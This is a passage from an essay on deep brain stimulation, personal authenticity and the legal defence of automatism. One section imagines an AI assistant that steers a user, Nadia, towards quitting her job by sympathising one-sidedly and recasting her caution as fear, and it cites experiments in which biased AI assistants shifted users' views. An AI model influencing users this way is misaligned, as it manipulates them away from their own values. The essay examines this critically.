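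A recent count also seems to support Gilbert. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, reviewed 77 publications from 2014 to 2024. Sixty-five were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two contained quantitative data. But the reviewers included only publications that discussed ethics, so they would have excluded a clinical study that measured personality without discussing ethics. Their count is therefore a better guide to what ethicists write than to how much evidence exists.

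The journal *Neuroethics* devoted a special issue to replies to the 2018 paper, including Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera's "It's not just counting that counts" and a reply by Alexandre Erler, whose title asked whether one could deflate the bubble "without deflating ethics". According to Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, some critics clarified the disputed terms, some offered evidence from their own research, and some objected to the paper's method or findings.

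The critics have a good point about what doctors should tell patients. A few well-described cases can show that such changes happen, and a patient deciding about brain surgery would want to know that even if nobody knows how common they are. But she can't learn from cases how likely the changes are to happen to her, or whether the electrodes would be the cause. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen themselves accept that unintended changes "remain a critical ethical concern", so much of the disagreement is about frequency and cause.

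### Asking before the operation

Patients interviewed only after surgery have to rely on memory to describe what they were like before it. In *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020) avoided relying on memory by interviewing 11 Parkinson's patients shortly before their operations, and separately interviewing a relative of each. They spoke to nine of the pairs again about nine months after surgery.

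Some relatives already felt estranged at the first interview. In nearly the same words as Adrian's wife, one said of her husband, who had developed compulsive behaviour but had not yet had his operation, "He’s definitely not the man I married." If the researchers had met the couple only after the operation, they could easily have attributed the change in him to the electrodes.

After surgery, several patients who had done well said they had their "old self" back, and their relatives agreed. Four of the nine reported happier or lighter moods, while five had become angrier or more irritable. Most said they still felt like themselves. The changes that patients or relatives attributed to stimulation were mostly brief or minor, though they could be alarming. One man talked without stopping and acted on every impulse until a neurologist adjusted his stimulator. His partner was relieved, but she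 said the adjustment had been like coming off a drug for him. He did not mention the episode in his own interview.

People also disagreed about whether DBS or Parkinson's caused such changes. One patient blamed DBS for his temper because it had come on suddenly, whereas Parkinson's had always affected him gradually. A caregiver describing similar outbursts suspected the disease, because she knew another placid man with Parkinson's who had become just as exasperated.

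Merner and colleagues turned this kind of interview into a measurement. Before surgery, each patient named the three characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their care partners separately marked on a line how strongly the patient showed each one, and did so again 6 and 12 months after the operation. Because patients named the characteristics in advance, what counted as a loss depended on their own values, and nobody could pick characteristics afterwards to suit the outcome. Patients most often chose characteristics related to positive emotion, such as humour, optimism and friendliness.

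The sample was also less selective than most. The researchers approached 58 consecutive patients whom the Cleveland Clinic had approved for surgery. Fifty-two took part, and 49 completed all three assessments with their care partners. On average, both patients and partners rated the valued characteristics higher after surgery. For individuals, Merner and colleagues counted a rating change of at least one standard deviation at six months as meaningful.

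| Marked changes at six months | Patients' own ratings | Care partners' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People with a gain in at least one characteristic | 23 | 21 |
| People with a loss in at least one characteristic | 4 | 4 |
| Total gains | 38 | 37 |
| Total losses | 5 | 5 |

The other 22 patients' own ratings did not change markedly in either direction. Some of the changes must be noise, because people don't mark a line in the same place twice. But noise alone would produce about as many losses as gains, and gains outnumbered losses by more than seven to one. The gains also did not correlate with improvement in movement, so patients were probably not just rating how well they could walk.

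The study is much weaker on what caused the changes, because it had no control group, which Merner and colleagues don't list as a limitation. People tend to agree to brain surgery when things are going badly, and some would have felt better later anyway. Hope and the attention of a clinical team may have helped too. Merner and colleagues doubt that patients were justifying their decision to themselves, since the ratings came months after surgery, but patients may still want to believe months later that the surgery was worthwhile. On the other hand, Parkinson's gets worse with time. Similar patients without surgery might have declined, which would make the real benefit larger than the measured one. The disease might also explain some of the losses, two of which were in thinking skills.

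All the patients came from one surgical centre, nearly all were white, and each had a care partner willing to take part. With only 49 people, four losses are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 20%.

A more basic problem is that a list of feared losses can't capture new traits or behaviours. A man who named his honesty, humour and memory could keep all three and still take up gambling. Merner and colleagues partly addressed this by asking how far the patient's thoughts, feelings and actions had stayed the same since the first symptom. But a single overall rating marked on a line would not show what was new.

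### When patients and relatives disagree

*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) did have a comparison group, and its results are less encouraging. The study included 17 Parkinson's patients with DBS and 15 with a pump that delivers the drug levodopa into the intestine. Patients and close relatives looked back and judged whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began.

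Relatives reported more neuroticism, meaning anxiety and emotional instability, in 14 of the 17 DBS patients, but also in 11 of the 15 pump patients, who had no electrodes in their brains. The disease, ageing or changes in medication could have contributed in both groups.

The percentages may overstate the changes. Scharfenort and colleagues counted a trait as changed whenever the increases and decreases across its items did not cancel out, so a shift on one item out of eight was enough. The DBS patients also had to remember further back. They had typically started treatment four years earlier, compared with six months for the pump patients.

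These differences in method may explain much of the contrast with the results of Merner and colleagues, who took ratings before surgery and used a stricter threshold for counting a change. Both results could also be right, since a person can keep her kindness and sense of humour while becoming more anxious.

Patients and relatives differed significantly on only one trait, agreeableness, and only in the DBS group. Eight of the 17 patients thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable (seven in the paper's results section, four in its abstract). It isn't obvious who judges better. In a study of 40 Parkinson's patients that de Haan and colleagues cite, relatives noticed that patients had become less thoughtful and more impulsive, but the patients did not. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, also conclude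 from their review that caregivers often see such changes more clearly. Patients who become careless because of stimulation could also be less likely to notice the change.

But relatives have their own interests. Someone who has grown used to a passive partner may not welcome a more assertive one. Shaw and colleagues describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who preferred her more "normal" self after DBS, while her family worried that her political and religious views had changed. Relatives of people with OCD may never have known them without the disorder.

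### Impulse control disorders

Some people with Parkinson's begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex in ways they can't restrain. Doctors call these impulse control disorders, and the hypersexual patient Doshi and Bhargava described is an extreme example. Doctors usually suspect the drugs that treat Parkinson's. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in both movement and reward. Levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, and dopamine agonists, which imitate it, make up for the shortage in the brain's movement circuits but can overstimulate its reward circuits.

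Studies conflict on whether DBS relieves impulse control disorders, according to a review by Eisinger, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues (2019), *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*. DBS might be expected to help, because patients who move better can usually take less medication. In one large study, the disorders went away after surgery in 69% of the patients who had them. In another, they persisted or got worse in 71%. Across 19 studies, an average of about 15% of patients developed a new disorder after the operation.

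That 15% includes some cases that would have appeared without surgery, since Eisinger and colleagues also cite a study in which 46% of people with Parkinson's developed an impulse control disorder within five years. Other cases go unrecorded. Two-thirds of the specialist centres in one survey had seen new disorders after DBS, but only 13% consistently used a formal assessment. Patients may be too ashamed to mention the behaviour, or they may enjoy it and see no reason to bring it up.

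The effects of the disease, the drugs and the stimulation are hard to tell apart because doctors turn up the current and cut the drugs over the same months, while the disease progresses. If a man stops gambling, the lower dose may be the reason, but the drugs may still be responsible if he continues. In one large study, more than half of impulse control disorders persisted a year after patients came off dopamine agonists. Some people also develop such a disorder before they have taken any dopamine drug.

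There are also good reasons to suspect that the stimulation itself makes patients more impulsive. The subthalamic nucleus helps to stop actions already under way, and experiments show that stimulating it makes impulses harder to suppress, whether or not the patient is on medication. Some studies have found more impulsive behaviour in DBS patients even though their medication doses had fallen. Yet in a survey of 3,090 people with Parkinson's, those who had undergone DBS were no more likely to have an impulse control disorder. Small differences in electrode placement may explain some of the inconsistency.

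### What a sound study requires

A sound study would recruit consecutive patients at several centres and assess them before surgery, preferably more than once, to see how much the ratings vary without stimulation. It would need to be large, because the most serious effects are uncommon. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) puts the rate of mania with subthalamic stimulation at about 4%. At that rate, a study of 49 patients would have a 14% chance of seeing no cases.

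A study of whether stimulation changes patients would also need a comparison group. The strictest design is to operate on everyone but leave the current off in half of them for a while, without telling patients or raters who is in which half. De Haan and colleagues cite a depression trial that did this. After 16 weeks, 3 of 15 patients with real stimulation had responded, and so had 2 of 14 with none. If researchers had only interviewed the five who improved, all five might have described what the electrodes had done, though two had received no stimulation. This design is harder to use with Parkinson's patients, because they notice whether their tremor has stopped, and doctors can't spend years withholding a treatment that works. To study slower changes, researchers would have to use a comparison group of similar patients who are waiting for surgery or using drugs or a pump.

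Switching the stimulator off for a short time can help identify rapid effects, such as the change in Mr. B.'s choice of music, but it is less informative about slow ones. Gilbert and colleagues point out that stimulation may produce lasting changes in the connections between brain cells, so a trait that persists with the stimulator off could still be a result of stimulation. Researchers should therefore log every change of drug dose and stimulator setting with its date, and note where the electrodes are, so they can check what changed just before the behaviour did.

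Such a study should measure the characteristics that patients fear losing and include a formal check for new behaviour such as gambling. Researchers should question patients and relatives separately, and report where they disagree instead of averaging their answers. They should also ask separately whether a change happened and whether the patient regards it as his own. Adrian and his wife both think that he changed, but they disagree about whether the man who came out of the operation is the real Adrian, and no control group could settle that.

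## What makes a changed choice a person's own?

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a Dutch case report by Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had to choose between being lucid and being able to move. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus three years earlier, and the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. His judgement returned when the doctors changed the stimulator's settings, but then his Parkinson's symptoms confined him to bed.

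*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a patient who became manic when he received stimulation. When his doctors gave him the choice while he was lucid, he asked for the stimulation, although he would lose his competence again and have to live in a psychiatric hospital. We can ask whether his actions while manic were his own and whether his lucid decision to become manic again was his own, and the answers may differ.

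### Kraemer's dilemma

The obvious explanation is that he wanted to get out of bed. The philosopher Walter Glannon took this view, and saw the patient as giving up his mental competence for a better quality of life. Felicitas Kraemer suggested instead that the patient may have felt more like himself when he was manic. If so, he had to choose between autonomy and authenticity, because the mania that made him feel like himself also destroyed the judgement he needed to be autonomous.

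Kraemer had earlier brought authenticity into the debate about DBS in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011), which treats authenticity and its opposite, alienation, as feelings. Zawadzki's *Dimensions of the Threat to the Self Posed by Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021) describes two of the patients Kraemer discusses. An accountant said after his operation that he had been asleep for years and would now take his life in hand. A journalist had fought every day to be more than a sick person, and once stimulation relieved her symptoms, she had nothing left to fight and her life felt empty.

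But Kraemer had no statement from the Dutch patient that he felt like himself when manic. She imagined what he might have said, using other patients as a model. Richter calls this kind of interpretation somewhat speculative and notes that it rests on one patient's testimony. The patient's choice is not good evidence that he felt this way either. Someone in severe pain may take a drug that leaves her confused all day without believing that she is her real self when confused.

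Kraemer's description of the dilemma also depends on her using "autonomy" to mean mental competence. Wardrope replied, in *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), that authenticity is part of any autonomy worth respecting, so competence alone does not show that someone governs his own life. On this view, a lucid man estranged from his own values would be competent but not fully autonomous. The conflict would then be between competence and authenticity, but it would be no easier to resolve.

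Suppose a manic patient says that he has finally become himself. To decide whether to believe him, his doctors would need an account of what makes a trait or choice someone's own. The strength of his feeling would not be enough, because mania can make people feel certain of almost anything.

### A self to discover or to create

Pugh distinguishes theories based on what has changed from theories based on how the change came about. The most familiar theory, which is of the first kind, holds that each person has a true self, a stable core of character, and that a change is authentic if it fits that core. Even a radical change can be authentic, because a person may have been living against his own nature. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) gives the example of Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. On this theory, the ghosts help him discover that he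 was never a miser at heart.

To apply this test to the Dutch patient, we would need to know what he was like before he fell ill. If he had been bold and extravagant until Parkinson's made him cautious, his mania might be an exaggeration of his real character. If he had always been careful with money, his debts would seem out of character. His lucid decision would fit his true self if he had always been willing to give up almost anything to stay mobile.

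The main difficulty is identifying a person's core. Almost any transformation can look, in hindsight, like the discovery of something that was there all along, and many critics doubt that people have a fixed essence. The philosopher Neil Levy defends the more modest idea that people have changeable talents and dispositions that suit them to some lives better than others. This is easier to believe, but there are fewer cases in which it can settle whether a change is the person's own.

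Other philosophers, drawing on existentialism, think people create themselves. On this theory, a trait is a person's own if he chooses it or identifies with it on reflection. David DeGrazia adds that the person must be honest with himself, and must not identify with the trait mainly because of influences he would find alienating if he thought about them carefully.

The Dutch patient's lucid decision easily passes this test. It was a deliberate choice about how to live, and possibly the last important one he would be competent to make. His conduct while manic is less clearly his own, because he seems to have accepted the mania so that he could move, without wanting to become a manic person.

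Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that this theory cannot help someone who is unsure what she really wants. A woman with anorexia may wonder whether the wish to be thin is her own or comes from the illness. Under the theory, whatever she commits herself to after careful reflection is hers, but she doesn't know whether to trust that reflection.

### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's theory starts from people's desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict, for example, wants a drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act. On this theory, a desire is a person's own if he wants it to move him to act and endorses it wholeheartedly, without reservations that would make him reconsider.

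On this test, the Dutch patient's spending was his own if he was wholeheartedly pleased with it while manic, as a grandiose man may well be, but not if he wanted to stop and couldn't. His lucid decision is easier to judge, because he wanted to be able to move and nothing suggests that he wished to be rid of that desire.

The weakness of Frankfurt's test is that it is based only on how a person's attitudes fit together now. If the stimulation produced both the desire to spend and the pleasure in being a big spender, the two would fit, so the spending would count as authentic. If it produced only the desire, the spending would not count as authentic. A more thorough intervention would therefore pass the test where a limited one would fail, which seems backwards.

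John Christman's theory avoids this by taking account of how a desire arose. On his theory, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after long, undistorted reflection, knowing roughly where it came from. Feeling alienated means both feeling constrained by the desire and wanting to be rid of it. She doesn't have to actually carry out this reflection.

The man's delight in his spending while he was manic counts for little on Christman's test, because mania distorts reflection. He could judge it better when lucid, since he had regained his insight. If he looked back on the debts with horror, the spending was not his own, even though he chose to return to the state that had caused it. His wish to move again is much easier to accept as his own, because learning where it came from would hardly have turned him against it.

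Christman's test is hard to apply because nobody can observe a reaction under ideal conditions. Someone also has to decide what counts as a distortion. Most people would agree that mania is one, but low spirits are harder to classify. A sad person may be too pessimistic about an operation, or she may see its risks more clearly than she did when she was cheerful. If we assume that she judges better when cheerful, we have already decided part of what the test is meant to settle.

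### Life stories and lasting values

Marya Schechtman understands identity as the story a person tells about their own life. The person must be able to explain their actions and feelings, and the story must fit the basic facts about them and the world. It can be incomplete or somewhat inaccurate, but not delusional. A change caused directly by a brain electrode may fail the first condition, because the patient can't explain his new wishes in a way that connects them to the rest of his life.

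The Dutch patient's grandiose ideas probably fail the condition about facts. His lucid decision meets both conditions, since he could explain it in a sentence and he took into account his illness and what the stimulation would do to him.

Françoise Baylis accepts that identity is a story but thinks other people help to write it, and she is less worried about DBS. In *I Am Who I Am* (2013), she argues that the claim that DBS threatens identity is false if it assumes that identity stands still, and trivially true if every dramatic event that enters a life story counts as a threat. Otherwise, she thinks it is aimed at the wrong target, because the real threat is other people's discrimination against those with disabilities. In reply to Schechtman, she says that the patient's consent to treatment can itself explain the change. This works well for the Dutch patient's second decision, when he knew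 about the mania, but less well for the original operation, because agreeing to treatment for a movement disorder doesn't explain why he became grandiose.

People can tell a convincing story about almost anything, which is a problem for both versions. Zawadzki reports the objection that these theories can't easily distinguish a true story from one that a person has made up without realising it. He adds evidence that people with severe amnesia may still know what they are like, even when they can't recall the events of their lives. Baylis's version also needs a way to settle disagreements, such as the one between Adrian and his wife over who he really is.

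Pugh and colleagues combine discovery with creation. They develop the philosopher Laura Ekstrom's idea that the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together in a person's life. Such values tend to last because the person has reasons for them, can defend them, and feels comfortable owning them. They can change, but each change must make sense to her in light of something she already values. Pugh and colleagues compare this to a crew rebuilding a raft at sea, who can eventually replace every plank but have to stand on some while they change the others. On this reading, Scrooge really was a miser, and the ghosts changed his mind by showing him that he would die alone and despised, which he already thought was bad.

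This theory also distinguishes traits from values. The hypersexual patient had urges he rejected, so he could still weigh them against the relief of his Parkinson's symptoms. But a patient whom stimulation has made apathetic may say he wants to continue treatment only because he no longer cares what it has done to him. Pugh and colleagues would give that preference less weight, especially if he says something different with the stimulator off.

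For the Dutch patient, this means looking for values that lasted. If he had long cared about moving around and looking after himself, his lucid decision was his own. The values he had while manic probably were not, unless they came from his earlier life. His lucid preference also deserves more weight than anything he said while manic, because when lucid he could still judge the mania from outside it.

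The theory is weakest when a person has two sets of values, each consistent in itself. Some people with anorexia describe having one set that favours staying thin and another that favours recovery. Any value such a person uses to choose between them already belongs to one of the sets. Pugh and colleagues admit they have no easy answer. They also accept that someone who has built her life around anorexia for many years may hold its values authentically, a conclusion many doctors would resist.

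### When the influence also produces the approval

All these theories rely at some point on the person's own judgement, or on what we can infer about it. But the influence may have changed that judgement as well as the choice. Suppose a stimulator makes a woman reckless and also makes her think that caution is contemptible. If we ask whether she stands by her recklessness, she will sincerely say yes. We learn very little from her answer, because the stimulator would have produced it whether or not the recklessness suited her.

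One advantage of DBS is that doctors can often switch it off and ask the patient again. Meier and D'Sa want doctors to offer this to patients who face other medical decisions. In their hypothetical case, Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, she is in low spirits and prefers a simpler operation that will leave the cancer in place, but with it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She can understand and weigh the options in both states, so a standard test of competence would not reveal that her preference depends on the stimulator.

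If the answers differ, the doctors could follow the one Ruth gave in her usual state, or her earliest or latest answer. They could also look for a treatment she would choose in both states. The most thorough method is to write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. This might reveal that one answer rests on a passing mood. But the stimulator is either on or off whenever she reads the reasons, so she can never compare them from a neutral state.

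The answer a person gives without stimulation may not be the authentic one either. Meier and D'Sa point out that a device may begin as an outside influence and become part of who someone is. Switching it off may also bring back an illness that distorts judgement more than the device did.

Some approval should count even if the influence itself produced it, because ignoring all such approval would rule out too much. Parents give their children values, and also the standards by which the children later approve of those values. Someone who learns to love opera acquires both the taste and the ear she uses to judge that the taste is worth having. Nobody should discount a patient's belief that her life is worth living just because treatment for depression helped to produce it.

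A better approach is to look for support that doesn't depend on the change. A woman who asks for treatment because she wants to care about her children again can recognise her recovery as what she hoped for. Similarly, Pugh and colleagues argue that if a patient who agrees to DBS for anorexia loses her desire to stay thin, the change makes sense in light of her earlier wish to change, even if she doesn't know how DBS works. But if a stimulator replaced all her values at once, none of her old values would give her a reason to accept the new ones, so her approval would show only that the new values agree with each other.

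But a choice can conflict with a person's earlier values and still be her own, because those values were influenced too. Adrian's OCD, for example, had shaped most of what he valued before his operation. Support in a person's past makes her approval better evidence that the choice is her own, but it can't reveal a self that nothing has influenced.

### Good changes and the true self

Friends and relatives can say whether a change fits what they know of someone, but their judgements are predictably biased. Pugh and colleagues cite a review by George Newman and others, which found that people tend to pick out good features, especially morally good ones, when they describe their own or someone else's true self. People also tend to think of these features as deep, fixed and biological.

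So when someone says that a change has brought out the real person, they may partly mean that they approve of the change. If stimulation had made the Dutch man generous and patient instead of grandiose and indebted, many people would probably have said that it revealed who he really was, even though the electrodes would have caused the change in the same way. The tendency isn't universal, since De Haan's patient Janet disliked her new bluntness but still thought it was who she was.

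How people use the phrase "true self" doesn't show that true selves are good, or that they exist. But Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill have suggested using shared values in hard cases. If a patient alternates between two states of mind with different values, and only one set of values is within the range that people generally regard as reasonable, that may be a reason to think that set better expresses the patient's true self. This would give doctors at least some basis for judging which values to treat as the patient's own.

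Pugh and colleagues object that authenticity matters because it makes a life someone's own, so measuring it by what other people value is odd. Doctors could also override an eccentric patient while claiming to respect who she really is. If the doctors think her choice will harm her, it would be more honest to say so. In a 2017 reply, also titled *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Nyholm and O'Neill agree that the true self is partly discovered and partly created. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to do when a patient's own values give no clear answer.

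### Leaving a job after three months of advice

Imagine that Nadia has worked in a city council's payroll office for eleven years. She talks to an AI assistant every evening for three months, then resigns to train as a garden designer. Six months later she has less money but says leaving was the best thing she has ever done.

In one version, she had wanted to leave for years, and her old messages to her sister are full of plans. The assistant helped her work out how long her savings would last. In another version, she used to be proud of the job. Her parents had been in and out of work, and she liked never having to worry about the rent. When she complained to the assistant about bad days, it sympathised and seldom asked what she liked about the work. It also began to describe her caution as fear, and by the third month she did too.

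| Test | She had wanted to leave for years | The wish arose during the talks |
|---|---|---|
| True self | Probably her own | Depends on whether her caution or her new boldness is closer to her core |
| Created self | Her own | Her own if she chose it deliberately and is honest with herself about the influences |
| Frankfurt | Her own | Her own, because she endorses it without reservation |
| Christman | Her own | Depends on how she would react if she understood what happened in the talks |
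| Life story | Her own | Her own if she can explain the change and her explanation is true |
| Lasting values | Her own | Her own only if something she already valued gave her a reason to leave |

The tests agree that Nadia's decision is her own in the first version, even though she might never have resigned without the assistant. The assistant steered her, but it helped her act on a wish she already had. So an AI can change a decision without making it inauthentic.

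In the second version, Frankfurt's test and the lasting-values test can give opposite answers. Nadia now wants to be someone who takes risks and has no doubts about it, which is enough to pass Frankfurt's test. On the theory of Pugh and colleagues, we also need to know what she cared about before. Perhaps she had always wanted to be independent and had relied on a steady salary for that. The assistant might then have helped her see that the job no longer gave her what she wanted, much as the ghosts did for Scrooge. If nothing she cared about before gave her a reason to leave, her present enthusiasm doesn't show that the decision was hers.

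Her old messages, or a friend who knew her well, could help to settle this. So could the record of her conversations with the assistant, which has no equivalent in DBS. Nadia can check who first mentioned resigning, whether the assistant brought up her pension, and when "careful" became "afraid". This makes Christman's test easier to apply, because she can learn much about where her wish came from.

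Suppose she reads the conversations and is dismayed to find that the assistant encouraged every complaint and ignored everything that counted against leaving. Her dismay would be strong evidence that the decision was not fully hers, because she would be turning against a choice she had been happy with. If she reads them calmly, that is weaker evidence that the decision was hers, since the conversations may have shaped the values she now judges them by. The users who regretted sending AI-written messages at least still had a standard by which to object.

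Nadia can't repeat the decision without the assistant's influence. She could stop using it for a month, but she would still remember its arguments and have the habits of thought she picked up from it. Ruth would also remember what she had said with the stimulator on. But most of its effect on her mood would be gone within hours of switching it off, whereas nobody knows how long the effects of three months of conversation last, or whether they ever wear off.

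In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that decision-support AI systems can bias how people form their values. They therefore think a decision's fit with the values a person holds when she makes it is not a sufficient test, because those values may themselves come from an inauthentic process. They propose that, at a minimum, a person must in principle be able to become aware that her values have shifted, since otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits her most central commitments.

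Two experiments show how people can pick up a system's bias. Vicente and Matute gave participants biased AI help with classifying medical images. The participants made more errors in the direction of the bias than people without help, even after the help stopped. Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that was biased for or against it. Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, compared with 30% when it opposed their view.

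Buijsman and colleagues infer that small shifts of this kind could build up over repeated use, which is plausible, but the experiments don't show it. Misclassifying an image doesn't involve a change in values, and an opinion about social media is much less central to most people than their attitude to work, money or risk. The image experiment included only one task after the help ended. Nadia spent three months talking to an assistant about her own life, which nobody in either experiment did, and she could also have heard opposing views from her sister or her colleagues during that time.

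The awareness condition is also fairly undemanding, since it requires only that Nadia could in principle notice her shift. She could do so by reading the conversations, so she meets the condition even if she never looks at them. Requiring her to notice each shift would be too strict, because few people could say when they took on the values of their parents or friends. The condition therefore rules out only some hidden influences, and whether Nadia's changed choice is her own depends mostly on whether the shift fits what she already cared about.

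The assistant's starting values also matter. Buijsman and colleagues cite several studies in which ChatGPT tended to reflect American norms and opinions, and they think people from other backgrounds are especially likely to take on values that don't fit their own commitments. If Nadia's salary supports her parents, and she was raised to put this ahead of enjoying her work, ordinary advice to follow her ambitions could move her further from her own values than it would move someone who already agreed with it.

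Some people would say that if Nadia is happier, it doesn't matter whether her choice is her own. James Hughes takes a similar view of medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. He thinks what matters is whether the drug makes people happier and better able to achieve their goals. Happiness does matter, and an authentic decision can still be a bad one. But even if the talks help Nadia achieve her goals, we still have to ask whether those goals are her own, because she may have taken them on from the assistant.

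People can grow into a choice that someone else largely made for them, as some do with a career their parents picked. If Nadia spends the next ten years designing gardens, makes friends through the work and organises her life around it, her love of it will be her own on almost any of these theories. But that wouldn't show that her decision to resign was her own when she made it.

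## When does the law say that a person did not act?

If Nadia had paid for her training as a garden designer by stealing from the council's payroll, a criminal court would have asked whether she took the money and what she intended, not whether the theft fitted her deepest values. Criminal liability also normally requires a voluntary act, and a few defendants plead automatism, claiming that their bodies moved without their conscious control.

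The Law Commission advises on law reform in England and Wales. Its *Criminal Liability* (2013), a summary of proposals, includes the example of a driver who swerves into a pedestrian because a swarm of bees has entered the car. The driver is awake and her own hands turn the wheel, but she doesn't choose to turn it, any more than someone with hiccups chooses to hiccup.

### Denying the act

A man who pleads automatism denies that he acted. Brudner writes in *Insane Automatism* (2000) that if his plea succeeds, his bodily movements "were not expressions of a mind or will". By contrast, a man who robs a shop because a gang has threatened to kill him admits the robbery and asks the court to excuse it.

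This difference affects who has to prove what. Prosecutors must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, including a voluntary act, so a jury that is unsure whether the defendant acted voluntarily must acquit. Whatever the charge, defendants can plead that they did not act, even if the crime requires no guilty mind. If the plea succeeds, they go free without treatment or supervision.

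Judges have therefore been careful about who may use the defence of automatism. The jury can consider it only if the defendant points to some evidence, and his own word is rarely enough. A defendant who claims he was concussed should be able to show that he had recently taken a severe blow, and one who claims he was sleepwalking needs credible support for it.

### Lord Denning's definition

In December 1960 George Bratty strangled an 18-year-old woman, Josephine Fitzsimmons, with her own stocking. He told the police that a "terrible feeling" had come over him and then "a sort of a blackness". His lawyers argued that he might have had an epileptic attack and acted as an automaton. The jury convicted him of murder, and he appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. Lord Denning's speech in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961) contains the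 definition of automatism that English lawyers use most often.

On this definition, an act is involuntary if it is "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", as in a spasm, a reflex or a convulsion. It is also involuntary if the person is not conscious of what he is doing, for example because he has concussion or is sleepwalking.

Denning also said that an act is not involuntary just because the person can't remember it afterwards, did not intend it, did not foresee its consequences or could not resist an impulse. Someone who knew what he was doing can't win an outright acquittal by saying he couldn't help himself.

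Bratty lost his appeal. The only medical explanation for the blackness he described was epilepsy, which the doctors and the judge treated as a disease of the mind. That left him only the insanity plea, which the jury had already rejected.

### Total loss of control

In a later case, Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992), a lorry driver ran into vehicles on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert witness, Professor Brown, said that the driver had been "driving without awareness", a trance-like state that can occur on long journeys on straight, flat roads. *Reforming automatism and insanity* (Claydon, 2015) quotes the Court of Appeal's ruling that automatism requires a "total destruction of voluntary control" and that "impaired, reduced or partial control is not enough". Professor Brown had accepted that a driver in this state could still steer, so the trial judge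 should not have let the jury consider automatism.

The rule can be harsh. In an earlier English case, a diabetic man with very low blood sugar drove about five miles in a confused state. At times he braked and steered around other traffic, so the court held that he had been driving and was guilty of driving without due care. Most people would hesitate to say he was in charge of the car in any ordinary sense.

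The Court of Appeal has been just as strict about bizarre or uninhibited behaviour. Coley had taken a lot of cannabis and may have been delusional when he attacked his neighbours with a knife. But he had dressed for the intrusion, armed himself and found the keys to let himself in, and the judges thought such conduct could be irrational without being involuntary. In a case they decided at the same time, McGhee had mixed alcohol with the sedative temazepam before attacking people at an off-licence, and Lord Justice Hughes said that "disinhibition is exactly not automatism".

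### The American list

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, relies on examples. Under section 2.01, nobody is guilty of an offence unless his liability rests on "conduct which includes a voluntary act", or on failing to do something he was physically able to do. The section then lists what does not count as voluntary:

- a reflex or convulsion
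- a bodily movement during unconsciousness or sleep
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion
- any other bodily movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual"

*Consciousness and the Criminal Law's Voluntary Act Requirement* (2002) notes that the drafters never defined "voluntary" and left that to the courts. Australia's federal code does define the term. According to *Voluntariness*, the Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, conduct is voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will. The Australian examples of involuntary conduct include acts during impaired consciousness "depriving the person of the will to act", but do not mention hypnosis.

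The words "includes" and "habitual" both matter for AI. A person can be liable for a chain of events that he started and then did not control, because his conduct only has to include a voluntary act. He also can't avoid liability by showing that he acted without thinking, because habitual acts count as voluntary.

### Two diabetic defendants

English courts also ask what caused the loss of control. If the cause was external, such as a blow to the head, the defendant may plead automatism and go free. If the cause was internal, a malfunction of his own body, his plea legally counts as insanity. He then has to prove it, and if he succeeds, the court can send him to hospital or put him under supervision.

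In *Regina v Quick* (1973), a nurse with diabetes was accused of assaulting a patient. He had taken his insulin that morning, then drunk alcohol and eaten little, and he said he remembered nothing of the assault. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and without food the level can fall so far that a person loses awareness. The Court of Appeal decided that the insulin, rather than the diabetes, caused any malfunction of his mind. Because insulin is an external factor, automatism was the right plea.

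The defendant in *R v Hennessy* (1989) also had diabetes, but had stopped taking his insulin because he was distressed after his wife left him. The police stopped him in a stolen car, which he could not remember taking. The disease itself had made his blood sugar too high, so the court held that the cause was internal. This left insanity as his only defence, and he pleaded guilty instead.

So two men can have the same illness and be equally unaware of what they are doing, yet the law treats the one who missed his medicine as insane and not the one who took it. The Law Commission also points out that the man with high blood sugar can plead insanity even if he kept some control over his movements, while the man with low blood sugar has no defence of automatism unless he lost all control. Lord Justice Davis called the distinction "illogical, little short of a disgrace" and wanted it abolished.

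Judges adopted the rule because they did not want to release someone whose illness might make him violent again, and an internal cause seemed more likely to recur. But the distinction is a poor guide to that risk, because external causes such as insulin can recur too. A man who takes insulin every day can have low blood sugar again next week. Brudner objects more fundamentally that the courts are restraining innocent people for what they might do in future. He would limit insane automatism to people whose mental disorder severely impairs their ability to run their own lives, which would exclude most people with diabetes.

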